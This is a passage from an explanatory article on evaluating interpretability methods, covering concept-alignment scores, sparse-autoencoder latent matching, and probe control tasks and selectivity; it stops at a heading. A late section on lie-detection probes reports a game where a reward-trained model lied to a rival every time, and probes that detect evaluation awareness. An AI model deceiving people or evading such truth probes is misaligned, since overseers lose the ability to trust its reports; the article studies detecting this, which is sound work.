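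To test the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed two representations of five mildly correlated concepts. In both, a feature lies between 0 and 0.05 if its concept is absent and between 0.95 and 1 if it is present. The exact value within these ranges is random in the pure version but encodes the state of the other four concepts in the impure version. They also calculated DCI disentanglement, a common measure of whether each feature helps predict only one concept.

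| Score | Pure version | Impure version |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Niche impurity (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

DCI barely changed, and three other disentanglement scores showed no significant difference. The oracle score detected the impurity but understated it. A predictor that read the bands perfectly would have produced a score of about 75%, so the small networks recovered only part of the hidden information.

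Impurity can affect whether correcting a model's concepts improves its answers. In one experiment, two bottleneck models had similar accuracy on both the concepts and the final task, but one used probabilities as its concept features and the other used unbounded numbers. Replacing randomly chosen concepts with their correct values improved the first model's answers but made the second's much worse. The second model had higher impurity on both scores. The two models were also corrected in different ways, but a comparison of two models with unbounded features showed the same pattern.

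Training on concept labels does not guarantee purity. Concept whitening, which trains features to line up with labelled concepts, had oracle impurity at least as high as that of methods trained without concept labels.

### Alignment as a causal property

The impurity scores measure what a feature can predict. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) instead define alignment by what happens when someone changes a concept. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each concept the person understands, who watches the model's features while turning them. The person can give a feature the same name as a knob if two conditions hold:

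- While that knob stays fixed, the feature doesn't change, whatever happens to the other knobs.
- As the person turns that knob up, the feature on average only rises or only falls.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, and the second makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. Suppose an object can have size 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a feature takes the values 30, 10, 40 and 20 for these sizes. If nothing else affects the feature, it is disentangled, but nobody could predict the fourth value from the first three. If its values were 10, 20, 30 and 40 instead, it would satisfy both conditions. The impure representation in the table fails the first condition, because changing any other concept shifts each feature slightly.

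Marconato and colleagues proved that aligned features can't leak, meaning they can't help predict something that depends only on other concepts. Suppose a model learns features for the shape and size of a white figure on a black background. Those features leak the figure's position if they help predict whether it is near the top right or the bottom left.

Alignment in this sense depends on the person. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. Alignment also need not be perfect, since people communicate well enough when they give the same word slightly different meanings.

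The definition is harder to turn into a number. One option is linear DCI, which predicts the concepts from the features with a linear model and checks whether each feature has weight for only one concept. A perfect linear DCI score implies both conditions, but an aligned feature can score lower. For example, a feature equal to the cube of an object's size always rises with size, but a straight line can't fit the relationship exactly. Marconato and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the conditions separately, using interventions for the first and a rank correlation for the second. They found no existing metric suited to concepts that affect one another, such as a metal's temperature and its colour.

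### One term, several quantities

Other papers use "concept alignment" for quantities that have little to do with these definitions. In *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025), it means the cosine similarity between two images' lists of concept activations, averaged over pairs of images from the same class. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. Adding a layer of logical operations to a bottleneck model raised the score from 0.862 to 0.928 on bird photographs and from 0.994 to 0.9996 on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

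An encoder that ignores its input gets the maximum alignment score. If every image produces the activations 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, every pair has a cosine similarity of 1, although the activations contain no information about the images. The formula doesn't compare images from different classes. It also doesn't use concept labels, so the score doesn't measure whether the concepts are correct.

Encoders that respond to the input can also score too high. The activation lists (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) rank three concepts in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.95. The accuracy of Vemuri and colleagues' model on the birds rose from 75% to 81%, which shows that it is not a constant encoder, but the alignment score does not show this. Subtracting the average similarity between images of different classes from the score would at least give a constant encoder a score of zero.

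In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use alignment to check whether a network relies on approved concepts. They take the images that activate a neuron most, embed them with an image-text model such as CLIP, and average the embeddings. A neuron's valid alignment is its highest similarity to any concept on an approved list, minus its similarity to an empty description. Its spurious alignment is the same measure for a list of concepts the network shouldn't rely on.

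Suppose a neuron used to recognise oxen has a similarity of 0.18 to "curved horns", 0.27 to "palm tree" and 0.20 to the empty description. Subtracting the similarity to the empty description gives a valid alignment of −0.02 and a spurious alignment of 0.07. In a real image classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found neurons for palm trees and carts among those that mattered for "ox". They then generated images with a cart, palm trees and a person but no ox, and the classifier ranked "ox" among its top five answers for more than half of them. The score covers only a neuron's top images and depends on the auditor's lists and on how CLIP measures similarity.

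In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) score concept alignment in their language model, Steerling-8B, which has a learned direction for each of more than 33,000 named concepts. They list the tokens that a direction makes most likely, and another language model rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens fit the concept's name and description. A high rating shows that the direction promotes suitable words, but not that Steerling-8B detects the concept in a text, which they measure separately.

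The term can also refer to a comparison that involves no human labels. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) study alignment between the features of different models, which they say "remains poorly defined". They distinguish whether one model's representations can be translated into another's from whether the individual features match one to one. Training for one did not reliably produce the other.

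### Matching several latents to one concept

Klotz and colleagues use "alignment" to mean agreement with human labels, and score an SAE's latents as a set. They trained SAEs on image representations from CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They used bird photographs from the CUB dataset, labelled with 312 attributes, and everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, labelled with 80 kinds of object.

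The simplest score takes the single best latent for each concept, as in one-to-one matching by IoU, and averages the F1 values. But an SAE may split a concept over several latents, none of which matches it well alone. Klotz and colleagues therefore build a group of latents for each concept:

1. Start with all the images that have the concept.
2. Find the latent that best matches the images still on the list, and add it to the group.
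3. Remove the images on which this latent is active from the list.
4. Repeat until a new latent no longer improves the group's F1 on the original labels, or the group has three latents.

The group counts as active if at least one of its latents is active, which is a logical OR. False alarms from each latent therefore add up, whereas other latents can make up for missed cases. For this reason, step 2 works best with a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

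F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of 100 birds have a striped belly, and an SAE has one latent for fine belly stripes, another for bold belly stripes, and a broader one for stripes anywhere on the bird.

| Latent | Birds on which it is active | Of these, with a striped belly | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine belly stripes | 10 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
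| Bold belly stripes | 10 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stripes anywhere | 36 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

One-to-one matching picks "stripes anywhere" and gets an F1 of 0.71. The greedy method with F0.5 starts with "fine belly stripes", which leaves ten birds uncovered. It then adds "bold belly stripes", which covers eight of them. The group is active on 20 birds, 18 of them correctly, so its F1 is 0.90. Adding "stripes anywhere" would lower the F1, so the search stops. If step 2 used ordinary F1, it would pick "stripes anywhere" first, have no birds left to cover, and stop at 0.71.

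Joining latents with OR handles only this type of split. Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with a different type, where one latent responds to stripes and another to the belly region, so identifying striped bellies would require AND. Suppose the stripe latent is active on 40 birds, the belly latent on 50, and both on exactly the 20 with striped bellies. Joining them with AND would match the concept perfectly. The OR combination is active on 70 birds and has an F1 of only 0.44, so the method would keep just the stripe latent, which has an F1 of 0.67.

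The greedy, step-by-step search matters. For one SAE with 256 latents, groups built this way scored 0.34 on COCO after correction for chance, compared with 0.08 for groups made of the ten individually best latents.

The correction is necessary because a larger SAE has more latents that might match a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues apply the same matching to an untrained SAE of the same size, with random weights, and subtract its score. If a trained SAE scores 0.45 and the untrained one 0.15, the corrected score is 0.30. The untrained scores rose steadily as the number of latents grew from 128 to 4,096. On CUB, all the trained SAEs scored well below classifiers trained directly on the image representations, which means that much of the information about the attributes was in the representations but not available as separate latents.

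### Changing one attribute at a time

A matched latent can still detect something that merely appears alongside the concept, like the water detector that matches "boat". In one SAE with 2,048 latents, the best match for "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. Detecting this kind of mistake requires a way to change one attribute at a time, like the knobs that Marconato and colleagues imagine. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make such edits to photographs. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird images, in which one attribute replaces another, and 2,534 pairs of scenes, in which one kind of object disappears.

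Their perturbation score, TAPAScore, measures whether the matched groups switch on and off as they should:

TAPAScore = average change in the added concept's group − average change in the removed concept's group

A group's change is 1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays the same. Suppose ten edits turn a plain belly into a striped one. The "striped belly" group switches on for seven edits and off for one, so its average change is 0.6. The "plain belly" group switches off for five and on for one, so its average change is −0.4. The score is the difference between these averages, 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, out of a maximum of 2. For scenes, where objects are only removed, the maximum is 1. A latent that is always active scores zero because it never changes.

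Human reviewers rejected 36% of the edited scenes that an automatic check had accepted, mostly because part of the object was still there. They reviewed every scene that remained in the dataset but not every bird pair, and a spot check suggests that about 10% of the unreviewed pairs are faulty.

Groups for attributes the edit was meant to leave alone also changed, in about 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, though the rate for birds is still about one in five. Some of these changes may come from faulty edits rather than from the latents.

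### Checks and dictionary size

To check the scores, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The uncorrected matching score dropped clearly in both control conditions, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing scores were worse at distinguishing trained SAEs from the controls. A score for how well an SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of similar images was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. A score based on predicting attributes from latents separated the conditions on COCO but hardly did so on CUB, and the monosemanticity score showed little sensitivity to the conditions on either dataset.

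Matching and perturbation scores can lead to different choices about how many latents an SAE should have. For SAEs that keep only the 32 strongest latents for each bird image, matching with CLIP improved up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the scenes, matching improved with size for all four SAE designs and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, TAPAScore declined for three of the designs, one of them only at 4,096 latents. A plausible reason is that having more latents gives more chances for one to match a concept's usual surroundings instead of the concept itself.

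With DINOv2, the declines were generally milder, and on birds one design had its best TAPAScores at the largest sizes. Across all the CLIP-based SAEs, better matching went with higher TAPAScores for birds, but the two were almost unrelated for scenes when groups of latents were used. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which is reasonable for these datasets but doesn't give a specific size that would carry over to a larger model or a longer list of concepts.

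### The monosemanticity score

The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, giving more weight to images with stronger activations. It doesn't require concept labels. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on two pictures of dogs and 0.5 on a picture of a car. The dog pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the car picture. If the weight of a pair is the product of its activations, the score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3)/2 = 0.6. Without the car, it would be 0.9. Dreyer and colleagues use a similar score called clarity, which is the unweighted average similarity between a neuron's top images.

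Because it needs no labels, the score can be high for a latent whose concept is missing from every list. But its values depend on the dataset. A latent with random activations scores roughly the average similarity between all the images, which can be high in a dataset like CUB, where every image shows a bird. This may partly explain why the score did poorly in the check by Klotz and colleagues. They also averaged it over all the latents in an SAE, although they acknowledge that it was designed for single latents. An SAE whose latents all responded to dogs would get an excellent average while covering only one concept.

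The matching score would penalise that SAE for every concept it lacks, but latents that match no concept don't affect the score. With 312 bird attributes and at most three latents for each, no more than 936 latents can contribute to it. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, more than three-quarters could be meaningless without lowering the score.

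## Probe accuracy and control tasks

Klotz and colleagues trained probes directly on image representations. A probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from all of a layer's activations together. Because a probe learns from its training labels, high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned as much as what the layer contains.

### How a probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes as a general tool for studying neural networks. The procedure has four steps:

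1. Run labelled inputs through a trained network and record the activations h at one layer.
2. Freeze the network, so that training the probe can't change it.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from h. A linear probe calculates softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are the weights it learns and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on inputs it has not seen.

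Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, they trained one probe at the input and one after each of the 16 blocks of layers to predict an image's ImageNet class. The probes' error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it fell at nearly every block in between.

These figures show that a linear classifier can use information about the class more easily in later layers, not that those layers contain more of it. Each layer computes its activations from earlier ones, so it can lose information about the input but can't add any. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw data for the same picture. The printout contains at least as much information, but nobody could quickly recognise the lion from it.

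They also suggested using probes to test whether a layer contains any information about a given factor, and researchers soon did this with language models. If a probe could predict parts of speech accurately, the researchers took this as evidence that the model had learned some grammar.

The original study already gave two reasons for caution. On handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe with too many inputs might overfit, which would make its results meaningless.

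### A task that a probe can only memorise

Testing a probe on new inputs can show that it has memorised individual training examples, but not that it has memorised something that recurs in the test data, such as words. Suppose a layer stores only the identity of each word. A probe could learn that "the" is a determiner and "happy" is an adjective, and then tag much of a new text correctly, although the layer contains nothing about grammar. More generally, Hewitt and Liang point out that if a layer preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

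Their control task measures how well a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they construct it as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one random tag for each word, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Give every occurrence of the word this tag, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

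A control task assigns each word a random tag that stays the same in every context. For example, "run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run", but if its assigned tag is "adverb", it counts as an adverb in both. Its grammatical role therefore doesn't help the probe, which can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

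Control accuracy has a ceiling, because a probe can't predict the random tag of a word better than chance if the word never appears in its training data. If 95% of the words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, and chance accuracy on the rest is 10%, the ceiling is 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 95.5%. Selectivity is highest when a probe is perfect on the real task and has memorised nothing. If such a probe gets 10% on the control task by always predicting the most common tag, its selectivity is 100 − 10 = 90 points. Selectivity can be negative if random tags are easier to learn than real ones.

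### Linear and nonlinear probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector based on the sentence it appears in. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that in this case had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

They also tested the probes on dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as "dog" for "the" in "the dog barked". In the control version, each distinct word has a fixed target, which is either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The simplest probe for this task is a bilinear one, which extends the linear probe to pairs of words. The table gives the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

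| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

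The paper's text reports a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe, but its table shows that this figure is for a version with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the inputs during training.

For part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe, making it an MLP, raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The MLP's advantage on the real task could therefore come entirely from its greater capacity to memorise. For dependency edges, the MLPs had a clearer advantage on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe can't extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt that a probe's accuracy reflects what the representation encodes, but it doesn't always justify choosing a simpler probe.

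The control task shows how much a probe can memorise, but it doesn't measure how much the probe memorised on the real task. The probes' errors give a hint of this. The MLP often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined two separate cues, the plural ending and the signs of a proper noun, to draw its own distinction.

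They also tried six ways of constraining the probes. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. A similar restriction on the linear probe's weights raised its selectivity to 33.0, with an accuracy of 97.0%. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. A penalty on large weights worked better for dependency edges, raising the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, although accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%.

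Dropout was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably make them more selective. It more than doubled the bilinear probe's selectivity but lowered both MLPs' selectivity on parts of speech. Stopping training early made little difference on that task. Both methods are commonly used to prevent overfitting, but a probe that memorises words can still do well on new sentences, so preventing overfitting does not necessarily make it selective.

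### Which layer represents parts of speech better?

Researchers often compare layers by probe accuracy. Several earlier studies had found that probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with linear probes and added an untrained network that received the same basic word vectors as ELMo. The control accuracies in the table are calculated from the other two numbers they reported.

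| Representation | Real task | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes are more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input. Word identity helps predict part of speech, so this could explain the first layer's extra 0.6 points of accuracy.

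This explanation weakens the case for the first layer, but it doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6.0 points on the control task, so the gain in selectivity comes entirely from the drop in control accuracy. Losing information about word identity could be enough to produce the same gain. The results support the narrower conclusion that a probe on the second layer reaches nearly the same accuracy with less opportunity to rely on memorised words.

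Selectivity is more informative in the comparison with the untrained network. The untrained network makes words much easier for a probe to memorise, yet the second layer is still 0.3 points more accurate, probably because it contains information about context that ELMo learned in training. Accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing to the second layer.

The pattern holds only partly for dependency edges. The bilinear probe's accuracy fell from 89.7% on the first layer to 84.5% on the second, while its selectivity was about the same, at 6.7 and 6.2.

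### Adapting the control to other data

A control task is useful only if it targets something that the probe could plausibly exploit. In part-of-speech tagging, that is word identity, and the original design still works well. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used it to test seven language models on six African languages. Selectivity was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo, whose language family is under-represented in the models' training data. They could not use the design for news topic classification, because each label belongs to a whole text. It is also unclear how to assign random labels to names that span several words, such as "Nelson Mandela". For these tasks they compared the models with random baselines instead.

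In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) extended the control to groups of words. They used probe selectivity to follow 12 concepts through the training of two language models. One concept is a word's probability given the previous word, so its control assigns a random value to each pair of words. Another is how common a word is overall, which is a fixed property of the word, so a probe can solve even the real task by memorising words. Selectivity on this task therefore measures how much more easily a probe can read a word's frequency than an arbitrary number, and does not measure anything about context.

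Position is the likely shortcut for probes trained on hidden states from a model's written reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied single states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer, and trained linear probes to predict this label. Earlier states recover the answer more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting how early a state comes.

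Suppose 60% of the states at position 10 are recovering but only 10% of those at position 100. If there are equally many states at both positions, a probe that knows only the position has an AUC of 0.77. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used two controls:

- The origin control gives all states at a position the same random label. A probe can learn it only by recognising positions.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The share of recovering states at each position stays the same, but the labels no longer depend on anything else about the state.

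The table gives averages over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Model | AUC, real labels | AUC, origin control | AUC, within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

Position alone can't explain the probes' success. These selectivities can't be compared with ELMo's, because chance is an AUC of 0.5, so even a perfect probe could reach a selectivity of only about 0.5. The averages don't show that Qwen's probe failed on a task about judging causes, where its AUC was only 0.52 and its selectivities were −0.02 and 0.04.

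*Refit the Probe* (2026) preserves still more structure by swapping whole label sequences between texts. On a nested-bracket task, the real probe scored 100% and the control probe scored 24%, the accuracy expected from position alone.

Barez and colleagues recommend that all probing studies report a control-task baseline, use the simplest probe that works, and repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. They describe a control task as one with random labels, but many ways of assigning random labels give the probe nothing to memorise. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task across all examples. Probes on 13 models scored between 69% and 91% with the real labels and about 33% with the shuffled ones. Since 33% is chance, subtracting it from the real-label accuracy does not measure how much the probes can memorise.

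*Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned a fixed random answer to each multiple-choice question. This looks closer to the original design, but words recur in new sentences, while a question may appear only once in a dataset. If so, the answers a probe memorised in training won't help it on held-out questions, and its control accuracy will again be close to chance.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) tested whether language models encode geography, using shuffled labels as a control. Probes were 81% to 87% accurate at judging whether two countries share a border, against about 50% for the control, so selectivity was between 0.30 and 0.37. A probe might have learned that Russia has many neighbours and Iceland has none, without learning where either country is. Shuffling the labels removes this pattern, so the control doesn't measure how much the pattern raised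 accuracy.

For numerical predictions, Liétard and colleagues replaced the difference with a ratio:

probe error reduction = 1 − error on the real task / error on the control task

If a probe misplaces cities by 3,000 km on average and the control probe by 6,000 km, the error reduction is 0.5. The measured error reductions for cities ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. Even with these reductions, the predicted locations of cities and countries were typically off by 2,500 to 5,000 km, so the probes could often identify the continent but little more.

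Other baselines don't use new labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a classifier that uses only the surface text. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the language model inferred anything. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), trained probes separate test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUC of at least 0.7, while random directions stay near 0.5. This shows that a random direction wouldn't work as well, but not what the trained probes detect, because the two sets of prompts came from different datasets and may also differ in topic or style.

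### When a control changes the verdict

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a control task reversed the probing result for six language models. Nadaf trained MLP probes to predict the answers to simple tasks, such as naming an object's colour, and counted a probe as correct if the answer was among its top ten predictions. On object colours the probes scored 82% to 88%, which would normally suggest that the models encode the colours, but the control probes scored 88% to 99%.

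The task has only about eight colours, so a probe with ten guesses can list nearly all of them without any information about the object. The control exposes this flaw, but it doesn't support Nadaf's conclusion that colour information is absent, because such information could barely raise the probe's score with ten guesses allowed. Checking only the probe's best guess would be a fairer test. The scoring worked better for naming an object's category, where the probe on one version of Gemma 2 scored 94% and its control 17%.

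Probes for truth and lies have a different weakness, which random labels can't reveal. In the probe's training data, true statements may also be the ones that the model assigns a higher probability or that comply with its instructions, so the probe can learn one of these properties instead of truth. Comparing the results with those from a model with random weights doesn't reveal the problem either. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes had an AUC of 1.0 on a trained Llama model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on one with random weights. The probes clearly depended on something the trained model had learned, but it could have been a property other than truth.

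A better check breaks the link between truth and the other property. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) does this with negation. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, however, the same probes had an AUC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they ranked false statements above true ones. They behaved as if they were detecting whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of what the sentence said about them. In the middle layers, the probes worked for both types of statement.

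von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. At first, each true answer followed the assistant's prompt and each false one followed the character's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, and also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with another property:

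- **Likelihood:** Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** The model plays a character who privately believes the false answer.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer is in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one follows the instruction, "[11]".

The table gives AUCs for four of the earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

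| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
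| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes seemed to detect falsehoods until they were tested with the same prompt for both answers. The other two earlier probes passed that test but failed badly when the true answer broke an instruction. The new probe's training data included cases in which the model was told to answer incorrectly, which partly explains its perfect compliance score. Its score on the characters is better evidence because its training data did not include them. But other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three special datasets but had an AUC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

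A type of probe that works well in one setting can therefore work poorly in another. Barez and colleagues cite a simple probe that detects hidden harmful behaviour in a specially trained model with an AUC above 0.99. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe of the same type, built from "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and its AUC on the characters was only 0.55, even with separate prompts.

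A better control can also reveal information that seemed lost. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. A version of Gemma 2 9B, trained with rewards for playing well, lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. This could suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth even from a probe.

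A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned the answer that the game requires instead of the true bit. With an ally, the two are always the same, so the training labels can't determine which one the probe learns. With a rival, they are always opposites, so an AUC of 0.006 for the truth is also an AUC of 0.994 for the required answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, its AUC for the truth was 1.000.

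Retraining a probe for each condition can also mislead. In the same game, Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive the rival, using 14 variants of the prompt. A fixed probe, trained once on a different prompt, had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000 with rivals across all 14 variants. Probes retrained on the ally conversations for each variant had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals, which on their own might suggest that the prompt changes how the model represents the truth. For one variant, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on the ally conversations.

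The probe trained on both types of conversation also had about twice as many examples, so Jayabahu does not attribute the whole difference between 0.006 and 1.000 to the ambiguous labels. The prompt also contains the secret bit explicitly, so the probe may only be decoding a copy of the input that the model never uses.

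## Description length, information and use as further tests of probes

Hewitt and Liang preferred probes that are bad at memorising. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued instead that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

### The case for the best probe

Pimentel and colleagues define probing as estimating the mutual information between the labels T and the representation R:

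I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's label without the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper limit. This cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label, and it equals H(T | R) plus a non-negative penalty for the probe's errors.

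Suppose the label entropy H(T) is 3 bits, one probe has a cross-entropy of 0.8 bits, and a better one has 0.5. The representation then contains at least 2.2 bits about the labels according to the first probe, and at least 2.5 according to the second. The better probe always gives the closer estimate, so on this definition there is no reason to restrict it.

Pimentel and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from two further premises. They argue that, under their definition, searching for syntax in a language model's vectors makes no sense because the answer is known in advance. The first premise is that the model gives every word in every sentence a unique vector. This is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, and it means that someone could in principle work out the sentence from its vectors. The second is the data-processing inequality, the theorem behind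 Alain and Bengio's point that a layer can't add information. Turning a sentence into vectors therefore can't add information about its grammar, and neither can turning the vectors back into the sentence, so the sentence and its vectors must contain exactly the same amount.

The proof also applies to an untrained network that gives every word in every sentence a unique vector. Such a network preserves all the information in each sentence, so mutual information can't show what a network has learned.

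Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. Because each word has one fixed tag in these tasks, the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorising words, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

### Ease of extraction

The usual reply is that information matters only if something can extract it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. They have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper proposes a measure called V-information, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors, V, can use:

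V-information = lowest cross-entropy without the representation − lowest cross-entropy with it

In the earlier example, two on-off neurons reveal the class only jointly, with class A when exactly one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, the mutual information between the neurons and the class is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than guess, so the V-information for linear probes is 0. Later processing can raise the V-information without changing the mutual information. If the next layer has a neuron that is on only for class A, the V-information rises to 1 bit.

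Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a reasonable thing to study, and their experiments show why. They compared vectors from the language model BERT with vectors from fastText, which represents a word in the same way in every sentence. BERT's vectors identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's do. The probe recovered 0.16 bits more from BERT in English but 0.13 bits less in Turkish, and it recovered more from BERT in only five of 11 languages. True mutual information can't be lower for BERT, so the shortfall must come from the probes, even though each was the best of 50 that the researchers had trained. A researcher who accepts the definition still measures how easily a particular probe can learn from a particular amount of data.

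Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure the information that a learner can extract from a representation after seeing N labelled examples. This measure starts at zero and can become negative. With very little data, probes on BERT did worse than a predictor that ignored the representation, because they overfitted. As N grows, the measure approaches V-information, or ordinary mutual information if the learner is flexible enough.

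### Counting the bits

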